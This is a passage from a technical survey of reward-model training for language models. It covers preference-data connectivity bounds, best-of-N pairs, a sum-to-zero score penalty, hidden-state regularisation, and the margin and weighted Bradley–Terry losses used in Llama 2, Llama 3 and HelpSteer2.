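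In the chain A–B–C–D, the gap between A and D is the sum of three estimated gaps, so their errors can add up. The mean squared error in the test gaps is at most the mean squared error in the training gaps multiplied by 2/connectivity, which is about 2.6 for the chain.

This simple case is a classical problem in statistics. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats the items as points in a graph and the compared pairs as lines between them. Its error bounds depend on the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the graph, and connectivity is proportional to that eigenvalue. With d items and n comparisons, the worst-case squared error, summed over the items, grows as d²/n if the comparisons cover all pairs or compare one central item with each of the others. It grows at least as fast as d³/n if the compared pairs form a chain, or if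 they form two fully compared groups with a single pair between them. A sparse set of pairs can therefore be nearly as good as a complete one if it is well connected.

Preference datasets often contain only one or a few pairs per prompt, which is too few to learn a separate score for every response. Reward models can still learn from such data because they apply the same parameters to every response, so what they learn from one pair carries over to others. The definition of connectivity accounts for this by requiring f and g to be functions that the reward model can represent.

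A reward model with a linear head scores a response by a weighted sum of features that a language model computes. For such a model, connectivity depends on the combination of features whose variation between paired training responses is smallest relative to its variation in the test. If no training pair contrasts a response containing invented references with one that has none, the weight on the feature for invented references can take any value without affecting the training loss. This is one way to explain why the wide model in the ice example overrated D.

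A more flexible reward model allows more choices of f and g, so its connectivity can only be the same or lower. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest calculating connectivity for a linear head as a first check. If it is poor, it will be no better for a larger class that includes the linear models.

Theories that study the policy directly also use coverage conditions. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the training prompts cover the relevant features, the policy's shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. The proof assumes that the true rewards are known, so the result does not account for errors in learning a reward model from preference pairs.

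### The accuracy bound

For any positive threshold k, the bound is

accuracy ≥ P(|true gap| ≥ k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

The bound holds with high probability over the random draw of the training pairs. The first term is the share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k. The second term limits the share of test pairs whose learned gap is off by k or more. "Complexity" is a measure of how easily the reward model can fit random noise, plus an allowance for unlucky samples. It shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. D is a constant.

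The proof combines four steps:

1. If the true gap is at least k and the error is below k, the lemma guarantees the right order.
2. The share of wrongly ranked pairs is therefore at most the share with true gaps below k plus the share with errors of k or more.
3. By Markov's inequality, the share with errors of k or more is at most the mean squared error divided by k².
4. The mean squared error on the test gaps is at most a constant times complexity divided by connectivity.

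Suppose 70% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 1, 90% have a true gap of at least 0.5, and D × complexity / connectivity is 0.1. With k = 1, the bound guarantees an accuracy of 70% − 10% = 60%. With k = 0.5, it guarantees only 90% − 40% = 50%, so k = 1 is the more useful threshold.

If connectivity were four times as high, k = 0.5 would give a bound of 90% − 10% = 80%. Doubling all the true gaps would have the same effect, because 90% of pairs would then have a gap of at least 1. Complexity typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so matching either change with more data alone would take 16 times as many pairs.

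These figures show how the terms trade off, but the bound can't predict a real reward model's accuracy. It covers the worst case and relies on Markov's inequality, which is often loose, and the accuracy it guarantees can fall below the 50% expected from guessing.

Wider true gaps also have a drawback that the example leaves out, because D depends on the largest scores allowed. Step 4 uses the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss, which is σ(gap) × (1 − σ(gap)). The curvature is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at 2, and about 0.00005 at 10. When the loss is nearly flat, very different gaps fit the labels almost equally well. Shah and colleagues likewise prove that the worst-case error becomes infinite if the scores have no upper limit.

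The same formula gives the amount of information one label provides about the gap. If an annotator prefers A to B in 99.99% of comparisons, a single label is enough to show the order but provides little information about the gap's size. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe an informative comparison as one whose responses differ strongly in features but whose outcome is still uncertain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours asking annotators about near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends pairs with moderate differences in reward that also cover a wide range of features.

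This advice is compatible with the bound because it concerns which training pairs to label in order to make the reward model's errors small. The first term of the bound describes the test pairs, where the model can make a large error and still rank the two responses correctly if the true gap between their scores is wide.

### Tests on synthetic data

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on 16 random vectors that served as both prompts and responses. A small neural network computed each response's true score as its similarity to the prompt, between −1 and 1. They generated preference pairs from these scores, trained a network of the same design with the Bradley–Terry loss, and measured accuracy on uniformly drawn pairs.

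The first experiment changed only the true gaps. For each prompt, the researchers replaced the original scores with ones spaced 0.125 apart in the same order, and generated new pairs from them. The reward model needed far fewer pairs to reach a given accuracy with these rank-normalised scores. The advantage was largest for responses whose original scores were closest together, and it shrank as the training set grew.

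Even with this spacing, the better of two neighbouring responses is preferred in the data only 53% of the time. The scores stayed between −1 and 1, so the experiment also avoided the drawbacks of very wide gaps.

This result does not show that adding a margin term to the loss would help. The experiment changed the target scores, and therefore how consistently the labels favoured the better response. A margin term doesn't change the labels. It widens the learned score gaps, often beyond the true gaps. Under the bound, the excess would count as error even when the responses are ranked correctly. The bound also applies only to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

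The second experiment kept the true scores fixed and changed the rejected responses, drawing each with a probability proportional to e^(α × score). Negative values of α give mostly low-scoring responses ("easy negatives"), and positive values give high-scoring ones ("hard negatives").

| α | Rejected responses | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | Almost all low-scoring | 0.033 |
| −4 | Mostly low-scoring | 0.957 |
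| −0.5 | Slightly more low-scoring ones | 3.967 |
| 0 | All equally likely | 3.280 |
| 4 | Mostly high-scoring | 0.489 |
| 16 | Almost all high-scoring | 0.006 |

Keeping the target scores the same required the probability of each chosen response to be proportional to e^((α + 1) × score). With α at −16 or 16, the chosen and rejected responses therefore both come from the same end of the scale, and few pairs link the two ends. At −0.5, the rejected responses lean towards low scores exactly as much as the chosen ones do towards high scores. The estimates at the extreme values of α varied a lot between runs but were always far below those at the middle values.

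Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, and the relationship was not perfectly consistent. This fits with connectivity being a worst-case measure, since the two reward models that cannot be distinguished using the data may both be far from the true one.

In the third experiment, the researchers multiplied the true scores by a factor β. A larger β widened the gaps between scores but lowered connectivity. They then compared uniformly drawn rejected responses with a distribution chosen to maximise connectivity. That distribution raised connectivity at every β, but it improved accuracy only when β was large, because at small β the gaps were too narrow for better coverage to help. A developer couldn't choose the distribution this way outside a synthetic test, because the calculation requires the true scores, which the reward model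 is supposed to learn.

### Four public datasets

The researchers also compared four public preference datasets, using a linear head on features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Another reward model labelled the test pairs.

| Dataset | What it contains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers' choices between an assistant's replies | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Responses annotated for harmlessness | 74.8% |
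| SHP | Reddit replies ranked by users' votes | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Responses from many models, rated by GPT-4 | 82.2% |

Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of gaps and connectivity, especially since the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and judges, whether people or models. Accuracy here means agreement with the other reward model, so a dataset can score well by sharing that model's biases. Larger reward models adjust their features during training, and experiments with a linear head do not capture how that affects the result. The true gaps are harder to check than connectivity because they depend on unobserved target scores. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure or widen the gaps in practice.

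### Choosing the best of several responses

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), by the same researchers, applies the theory to a common way of making preference data. A model generates N responses, and a judge picks the best one as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst of the others or one picked from them at random. With N = 2, this produces an ordinary preference pair.

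A larger N widens the true gaps. If the rejected response is an independent random draw, each extra candidate adds roughly log(F(y)/F(y′)) to the gap between y and y′, where F(y) is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than y. For responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the gap grows by about 0.41 per candidate.

A larger N also lowers connectivity, because the best responses appear in a larger share of the pairs. If the model gives the four responses about ice equally often, all six pairs are equally common when N = 2, and connectivity is 2.67. As N grows, pairing the best response with a random one comes close to comparing only A with each of the others, and connectivity approaches 1.33. Pairing the best with the worst comes close to comparing only A with D, and connectivity approaches 0.

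In synthetic tests, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few training pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 was at least as accurate as any larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

On prompts from UltraFeedback, a larger N again improved accuracy when pairs were scarce. As the number of pairs grew, N = 2 matched the accuracy of larger N but never exceeded it. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs did not cover all responses evenly.

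They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses uses most of the resources. A large N saves labelling work only if the judge can pick the best of many responses quickly, as may be possible with images. A knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, not the log₂ N given in the paper, which is the number of rounds. With N = 16, the 2,048 pairs would therefore need 30,720 comparisons, compared with 8,192 for the larger set with N = 2.

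Developers can also widen particular gaps by changing which responses the model generates. The gap between two responses grows faster with N if more of the model's responses fall between them in quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the reward model has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, adding low-scoring responses gave the clearest gain in accuracy. Adding high-scoring responses reduced accuracy substantially on that dataset, and also lowered it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the reward model has to tell correct solutions from plausible wrong ones.

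## Restraining extreme scores to improve ranking of unseen responses

Training with the Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening the score gaps between responses even when the reward model already ranks them correctly. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that this makes the reward model worse at ranking unfamiliar responses. They add a penalty meant to restrain extreme scores. A margin term encourages even wider gaps, so the two methods seem to conflict.

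### Unseen prompts and unseen response models

A response can be unfamiliar because of its prompt or because of the language model that wrote it. Hong and colleagues combine the two into four scenarios:

| | Response models in the training data | Other response models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the training data | In-domain | Response-disjoint |
| New prompts | Prompt-disjoint | Mutual-disjoint |

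Even the in-domain test uses responses unseen in training. The researchers used UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 language models, and treated ArmoRM's scores as true quality. For 51,200 prompts, they used two of the four responses as the training pair and the other two for the in-domain test. The remaining prompts, with all four responses, formed the prompt-disjoint test. For the last two tests, four language models from outside the pool wrote new responses to both sets of prompts.

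Hong and colleagues use "overoptimisation" to mean that a reward model's accuracy improves on the training and in-domain pairs but stalls or falls on the other three sets. Most papers use the word for what happens later, when a policy trains against the reward model.

### How widening gaps could produce extreme scores

The features that a reward model's output layer weighs and adds up form a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. With W as the list of weights,

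score = |W| × |h| × cos(angle between W and h)

where |h|, the norm, is the length of the vector h. The score gap has the same form:

score gap = |W| × |h(chosen) − h(rejected)| × cos(angle between W and the difference)

Training could widen the gap by lengthening W, but in the experiments |W| stayed close to its starting value of 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to W has length σ(−gap) × |h(chosen) − h(rejected)|. The difference between the hidden states is small at the start of training, and σ(−gap) becomes small once the gap is wide, so W changes little and the gap grows mainly through changes in the hidden states. Hong and colleagues found that the length of the difference between the chosen and rejected hidden states grew throughout training and varied increasingly between pairs, with a tail of very large values.

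If a hidden state doubles in length without changing direction, its score doubles too. An unfamiliar response might therefore get an extreme score because its hidden state is unusually long for reasons unrelated to quality. Hong and colleagues conclude that the spread of hidden-state lengths is the main source of overoptimisation.

Their measurements only partly support this explanation. With the ordinary loss, the norms differed between the training data and the unseen responses, and the penalty made them more alike. But the plotted norms lie between about 91 and 93 for one model and between 174 and 186 for another. Lengthening a hidden state by 2% raises its score by only 2%, so differences this small can't produce extreme scores by themselves. The growing difference between hidden states is a more likely cause, because two hidden states can move far apart by changing direction while their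 norms barely change.

### The sum-to-zero penalty

Training processes preference pairs in batches, here of 128 pairs. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR) adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)²

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the penalty is zero when the scores in the batch add up to zero. Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the third has unusually high scores. The last two columns show how strongly the penalty pulls each score down, omitting λ.

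| Response | Score | Pull from the formula | Pull stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, chosen | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pair 1, rejected | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pair 2, chosen | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pair 2, rejected | −1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Pair 3, chosen | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Pair 3, rejected | 4 | 1 | 1.33 |

The average score is 3, so the penalty is 9λ. Its slope is the average divided by the number of pairs, which is 1 for every response. Lowering all six scores by 3 removes the penalty but leaves the gaps at 2, 2 and 8, with the highest score still far above the others.

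Hong and colleagues instead give a slope proportional to each response's own score, which would pull hardest on the outlier. That slope comes from penalising the average of the squared scores, not from their formula. Such a penalty would be 27.7λ for this batch and would also narrow the gaps.

Over many random batches, the formula does restrain some outliers. A pair with two very high scores raises the average of any batch it falls into. If the pairs are drawn independently,

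average penalty = λ × [(overall average score)² + (variance of the pairs' average scores) / (pairs per batch)]

With 128 pairs per batch, this pull on outlying pairs is weak. It also depends only on each pair's average score, so a pair scored 20 and −20 adds nothing to the penalty.

A related penalty squares the sum of the two scores in each pair. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models that judge responses about images as well as text, tested this penalty with weights up to 0.1 and left it out of its default recipe.

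### Results in the four scenarios

Hong and colleagues trained reward models from four base models, with four random seeds each and λ = 0.001. They measured accuracy in the in-domain test and Kendall's τ in the others. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties accuracy is (1 + τ)/2. The table converts τ to accuracy this way so that all the results are on one scale. Each cell gives the accuracy with the ordinary loss, then with BSR.

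| Base model | In-domain | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 81.3% → 81.3% | 80.8% → 81.0% | 75.6% → 76.2% | 75.3% → 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2% → 84.2% | 84.2% → 84.2% | 78.0% → 78.1% | 77.8% → 77.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 84.8% → 84.9% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 81.0% → 82.0% | 80.5% → 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0% → 85.4% | 85.3% → 86.0% | 79.6% → 80.0% | 79.4% → 80.5% |

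New prompts hardly reduced accuracy, whereas responses from new models reduced it by about four to six percentage points. Part of that drop may have occurred because the new responses were harder to rank rather than unfamiliar. The four new models are all fairly small, so their responses may be closer in quality than UltraFeedback's, which come from models as different as Alpaca-7B and GPT-4.

BSR improved accuracy in 15 of the 16 comparisons, but by at most 1.2 points. The gains were larger for the 3B models and occurred mostly on unseen prompts or responses, as Hong and colleagues had predicted. The gains for Qwen2.5 1.5B were below 0.1 points.

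The researchers also tested three other losses:

- A hinge loss, max(0, m − score gap), stops pushing once the gap reaches m. It did slightly better than the ordinary loss in some tests and worse in others.
- A loss that also pushes every chosen score above zero and every rejected score below zero was less accurate than the ordinary loss in all 16 comparisons.
- A loss that divides the gap by the combined size of the two scores, √(chosen² + rejected²), had the lowest accuracy in all 16 comparisons.

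Hong and colleagues take the second result as evidence that boosting gaps harms generalisation. But that loss also imposes a fixed zero point. If a mediocre response is the better one in one pair and the worse one in another, the loss pulls its score in both directions. A margin term imposes no zero point. The problem with the third loss is that the divided gap can never exceed √2, so the reward model can't predict a preference with more than 80% confidence, even when the labels are unanimous.

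### RM-Bench and policy training

The next experiment used a larger base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and about 80,000 pairs from the public Skywork preference dataset. The researchers tested the reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of responses with subtle differences in content. The response with the more detailed or heavily formatted style is wrong in the benchmark's hard pairs and correct in its easy pairs.

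| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The reported gain of more than 5% on complex tasks is the rise in hard accuracy, which reached 7.9 percentage points at λ = 0.01. Easy accuracy fell by 6.5 points and overall accuracy did not change, so the penalty seems to have made the reward model less biased towards elaborate style without making it better at judging content. This could still be useful, since Hong and colleagues cite a finding that hard accuracy is the best predictor of the trained policy's quality, while easy accuracy hardly predicts it.

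The model with λ = 0 was the Skywork developers' release, so its training may have differed in other ways. But hard accuracy also rose with λ among the three models that Hong and colleagues trained themselves, so the penalty probably caused the increase.

In the first test of policy training, RLOO trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for five epochs against the reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B. The policy's ArmoRM score stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the BSR model.

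In the second test, the researchers used the 8B reward models to train another policy of the same size. They chose λ = 0.001, which had raised hard accuracy by 4.3 points. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a policy's responses with a reference model's and the win rate is corrected for length.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
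| Ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| BSR reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The paper's "7% increase in win rate" is relative and amounts to 0.61 percentage points. The roughly 40% drop in length is much clearer and fits the weaker bias towards elaborate style on RM-Bench.

### Keeping the ability to generate text

An earlier method, from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), also restrains the hidden states but does not penalise the scores. Turning a language model into a reward model requires a new output layer, whose weights are random at first. Training this layer can distort what the language model has already learned, which matters most for responses unlike the training data.

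Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the original output layer, which predicts text, alongside the new one, which gives the score. Both use the same hidden states, and training minimises

loss = (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text-generation loss

where α sets the balance. The simplest text-generation loss rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability. The researchers also tried two losses based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The simplest version gave the most stable results.

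The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2B. They were trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback, so the other two datasets test generalisation. Yang and colleagues also tested a loss with a margin term.

| Training pairs | Test dataset | Ordinary loss | Margin term | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 75.0% | 79.8% |
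| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 69.8% | 78.7% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.0% | 73.0% |

GRM's largest gains came on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On RewardBench, a GRM built on Mistral 7B raised the average score from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000 training pairs and from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000. Freezing the language model and training only a new output layer did worse than training with the ordinary loss, so the hidden states need to change.

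Yang and colleagues then used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, as Gao and colleagues had done. In best-of-N sampling with up to 405 responses, the gold score reached about 1.5 with a 7B GRM and 0.5 with an ordinary reward model. When they used PPO to train a policy against ordinary reward models, the gold score began to fall early while the scores from those models kept rising, whereas with GRM both scores rose. GRM also still performed well when they flipped 25% of the training labels.

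These gains are larger than those from BSR, but the experiments used different data and base models, and Hong and colleagues did not compare BSR with GRM. Neither method needs responses from the policy during training, unlike MetaRM, which adapts the reward model as the policy's outputs change.

### Whether restraint conflicts with a margin

Any pair's scores can be written in terms of their average a and their gap g:

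score of chosen = a + g/2

score of rejected = a − g/2

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on g, with or without a margin term, while the BSR formula depends only on the values of a. Training can therefore widen every gap while keeping the average score at zero, so the two methods do not conflict.

Restraining the score level a doesn't weaken policy training, because differences in score level between prompts cancel out in RLOO and GRPO. With less spread between prompts, the gaps between responses to the same prompt would account for more of the total spread on the common scale that Razin and colleagues used.

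The penalty and the margin would conflict if the penalty acted on squared scores, as the slope stated by Hong and colleagues implies. For two scores with average a and gap g, the squares add up to 2a² + g²/2, so this penalty grows with the gap. At λ = 0.001 the conflict would still be mild. When the average is zero, the ordinary loss and the penalty balance at a gap of about 5.8. A margin term of 3 would raise that gap to about 8.5, an increase of nearly the full 3 points.

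This treats each score as freely adjustable. In a real reward model, all scores depend on the same parameters, so a penalty on averages can also change the gaps, and a margin term can create new outliers. Hong and colleagues did not report how their penalty affected score gaps or reward variance, and did not combine it with a margin term.

Yang and colleagues' margin results don't settle whether wider gaps harm generalisation. For Gemma 2B, the margin term raised the RewardBench average from 68.2 to 70.2 when training on 400,000 pairs and from 64.5 to 66.1 on 40,000. For Mistral 7B, it lowered the average from 76.3 to 74.5 on 400,000 pairs and from 68.2 to 62.8 on 40,000. The margin term made best-of-N sampling more robust, though less so than GRM did.

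### Generalising across users' preferences

The four scenarios vary the prompts and the response models, but all use ArmoRM's standard of quality. Real users differ in what they want from an answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adjust to these differences.

Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to one request, written by language models in styles that vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response is then given its own prompt, which describes a situation in which that response fits best. In one item, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a prompt about drafting legal documents, while a long, conversational explanation suits a prompt about a workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

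Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting each pairing of a language model and a scoring method separately. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model ranks the intended response first out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Consistency is how often it ranks all four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Consistency |
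|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 63.89% | 40.48% | not shown here |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.38% | 31.07% | 58.76% |

A general language model prompted to rank the responses has the highest best-of-N accuracy, 49.27%. The Skywork model, which gives each response a single number, is almost as accurate and far more consistent.

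A reward model can be consistent but inaccurate. One that ignored the stated preference and always ranked the four responses in the same order would have a consistency of 100%, a pairwise accuracy of 50% and a best-of-N accuracy of 25%. The DPO model, with high consistency and low accuracy, is closer to this pattern than the Skywork model. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models directly for consistency by teaching them to give paraphrases similar scores, which also made them more robust to other changes in the input.

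All four responses in *RMGAP* are meant to be of good quality, so a low score doesn't mean that a reward model can't tell good answers from bad ones. The benchmark covers only preferences that the prompt states or implies, not those a reward model would have to infer from a user's past choices. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Zhou and Li did not test whether a higher score leads to a better policy.

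## Margins from human ratings in Llama 2, and their removal in Llama 3

A margin term can widen score gaps without conflicting with a penalty on extreme scores, but developers have to decide how large a margin to give each preference pair. Meta based the margins on its annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred the chosen response. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's second generation of open language models, reports that this adaptive margin raised accuracy slightly. Meta dropped the term from Llama 3 a year later, while other researchers looked for better ways to use the ratings.

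### The margin loss in Llama 2

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons on helpfulness and safety, in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, picked the better of two responses from different variants of the model, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The margin loss is

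loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected − m)

where the margin m depends only on the rating. Meta tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model. The last three columns show accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons.

| Rating | Small margin | Large margin | No margin: accuracy | Small margin: accuracy | Large margin: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
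| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Both sets of margins helped most on the pairs with the highest rating. The large margin did slightly better than the small one on those pairs, but worse than no margin on the most similar pairs. Overall accuracy rose by half a point at most, and the figures have no error bars. With 10,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 63% has a standard error of about half a point, although comparing models on the same pairs reduces the uncertainty.

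Meta's researchers argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. This would favour the large margin, but the ablation did not compare chat models trained using reward models with and without it. Their data also cast some doubt on the large margin, because as the chat model improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as negligibly better or unsure and a shrinking share as significantly better. In later rounds, the reward model therefore had to judge more of the similar pairs on which the large margin reduced accuracy.

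The margin also pushed scores on the test set towards the extremes, where they formed two groups. *Llama 2* calls this a "binary split pattern", and the large margin made it more pronounced. Meta's researchers warn that reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes like this, and they recommend further work on calibration. The split spreads out scores across the test set, but it doesn't necessarily raise the reward variance that a policy learns from. If most of the policy's responses to a prompt fall into the same group, their scores may still be close together.

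### How a margin changes the score gaps

*Llama 2* does not work out how wide a gap the margin loss favours, but the answer follows from the formula. A pair with a gap of g gets the loss that a gap of g − m would get without a margin. The push for a wider gap, which is the slope of the loss, shifts in the same way:

push without a margin = σ(−gap)

push with a margin = σ(m − gap)

At a gap of 1, a margin of 2 raises the push from 0.27 to 0.73. If the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order, with a gap of −3, the same margin raises the push only from 0.95 to 0.99, because the push cannot exceed 1. Most of the extra push therefore goes to pairs already in the right order.

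If annotators always prefer the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, with or without a margin. The margin only keeps the gradient larger for longer as the gap widens. With a margin of 3, the size of the gradient with respect to the gap falls to 0.12 at a gap of 5, instead of at a gap of 2 with no margin.

When annotators disagree, the loss has a minimum at a particular gap. Suppose a share p of them prefer response A, the rest prefer B, and the margin is the same whichever response wins. The average loss is

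−p log σ(gap − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−gap − m)

and setting its slope to zero gives

p·σ(m − gap) = (1 − p)·σ(m + gap)

Without a margin, the best gap is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that an annotator prefers A. With a margin, and with R standing for p/(1 − p), it is

best gap = log( [ (R − 1)eᵐ + √((R − 1)²e²ᵐ + 4R) ] / 2 )

| Share preferring A | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
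| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

When a reward model is trained with a margin, the gap between two responses' scores no longer gives the log-odds that annotators prefer one to the other, so developers can't convert it into a preference probability in the usual way. If 75% of annotators prefer response A, the usual conversion gives 86% with a margin of 1 and 98% with a margin of 3. If only 60% prefer A, it gives 91% with a margin of 3.

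The best gap is positive whenever most annotators prefer A, whatever the margin, so in this simple case the margin changes the size of the gap but never the order. The accuracy gains in Llama 2 must come from something the calculation leaves out. A real reward model learns from a limited number of pairs and uses the same parameters for all of them, so widening the gap for one pair can change the order of the responses in another.

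The calculation also uses the same margin for every annotator's choice, whereas Llama 2's margins depend on the rating. Annotators agree more often when responses clearly differ, so the largest margins mostly go to pairs whose gaps would be wide anyway, while pairs that annotators are unsure about get no margin. This uneven widening may help explain the split in the scores. It also matters for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the widening only if all of a prompt's gaps widen by the same factor.

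### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept Llama 2's training objective for the reward model but removed the margin term because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling". The paper gives no figures, so the size of the remaining improvement is unknown.

More data could plausibly reduce the value of ratings. A rating adds information to a single comparison, but the ordinary labels in a large dataset contain much of the same information. If correct answers beat half-correct ones 70% of the time and invented ones 95% of the time, a reward model can learn from the labels alone that the gap between correct and invented answers is larger.

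Meta also changed which pairs it trained the reward model on, which would have made the margin less useful. Annotators for Llama 3 still rated each preference on four levels, but Meta used the ratings to select training pairs, keeping only those rated "significantly better" or "better". Llama 2's large margins for those two ratings were 3 and 2, so a margin term would have varied little between pairs.

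The Llama 3 reward model was also used differently. The language model typically produced 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the one the reward model scored highest became training data for the next version. This method, best-of-N sampling, depends only on the order of the scores. Meta then trained the policy further with DPO, which does not use the reward model's scores, after finding that it needed less computing power and performed better than PPO. Wider score gaps would therefore have had little direct effect on the final policy.

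The removal of the margin in Llama 3 is thus weak evidence about margins in general, especially where a policy learns from the scores by reinforcement learning. It does fit common practice. According to Lambert's textbook, developers most often reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected response, and using the strength of the preference has not become standard.

Other developers adopted the margin loss. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a preference dataset of the same name, used it to train a reward model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers set each margin to the difference between two responses' ratings. The training data came from several datasets with different rating scales, so they rescaled the margins to lie between 0 and 1 to avoid the instability that the mismatch could cause. For datasets with only rankings, they set the margin to 0. Later methods also compute margins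 without ratings, either from models' scores or by comparing one preference with another.

### Weighting pairs by strength

In 2024, researchers at Nvidia compared the margin loss with a simpler use of the same ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the rating outside the logarithm to create the scaled loss:

loss = −m × log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

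Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with m = 3 has the same effect as three copies of that pair with m = 1.

If the weight is the same whichever response wins, it cancels, and the best gap for a contested pair is still the log-odds. If the weight depends on which response wins, the best gap is the log-odds after weighting. For example, if 75% of annotators rate A much better, with a weight of 3, and 25% rate B slightly better, with a weight of 1, the best gap is log(0.75 × 3 / 0.25), or 2.20. This is twice the 1.10 that the ordinary loss would give.

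The table compares how strongly four losses push for a wider gap when a pair has a rating of 3. The last row is for a loss with a target probability, explained below.

| Loss | Gap of −3 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Margin of 3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Weight of 3 | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Target probability σ(3) | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.04 |

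The scaled loss pushes the two scores apart hardest when a pair is in the wrong order, while the margin loss keeps pushing them apart long after the order is right. Wang and colleagues argue against the margin loss on similar grounds. At a gap of 1 and a rating of 3, the order is right, but the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss. They suggest that such a high loss could lead the reward model away from correct predictions. The margin loss never pushes a pair towards the wrong order, but widening that pair's gap may disturb the scores of other pairs.

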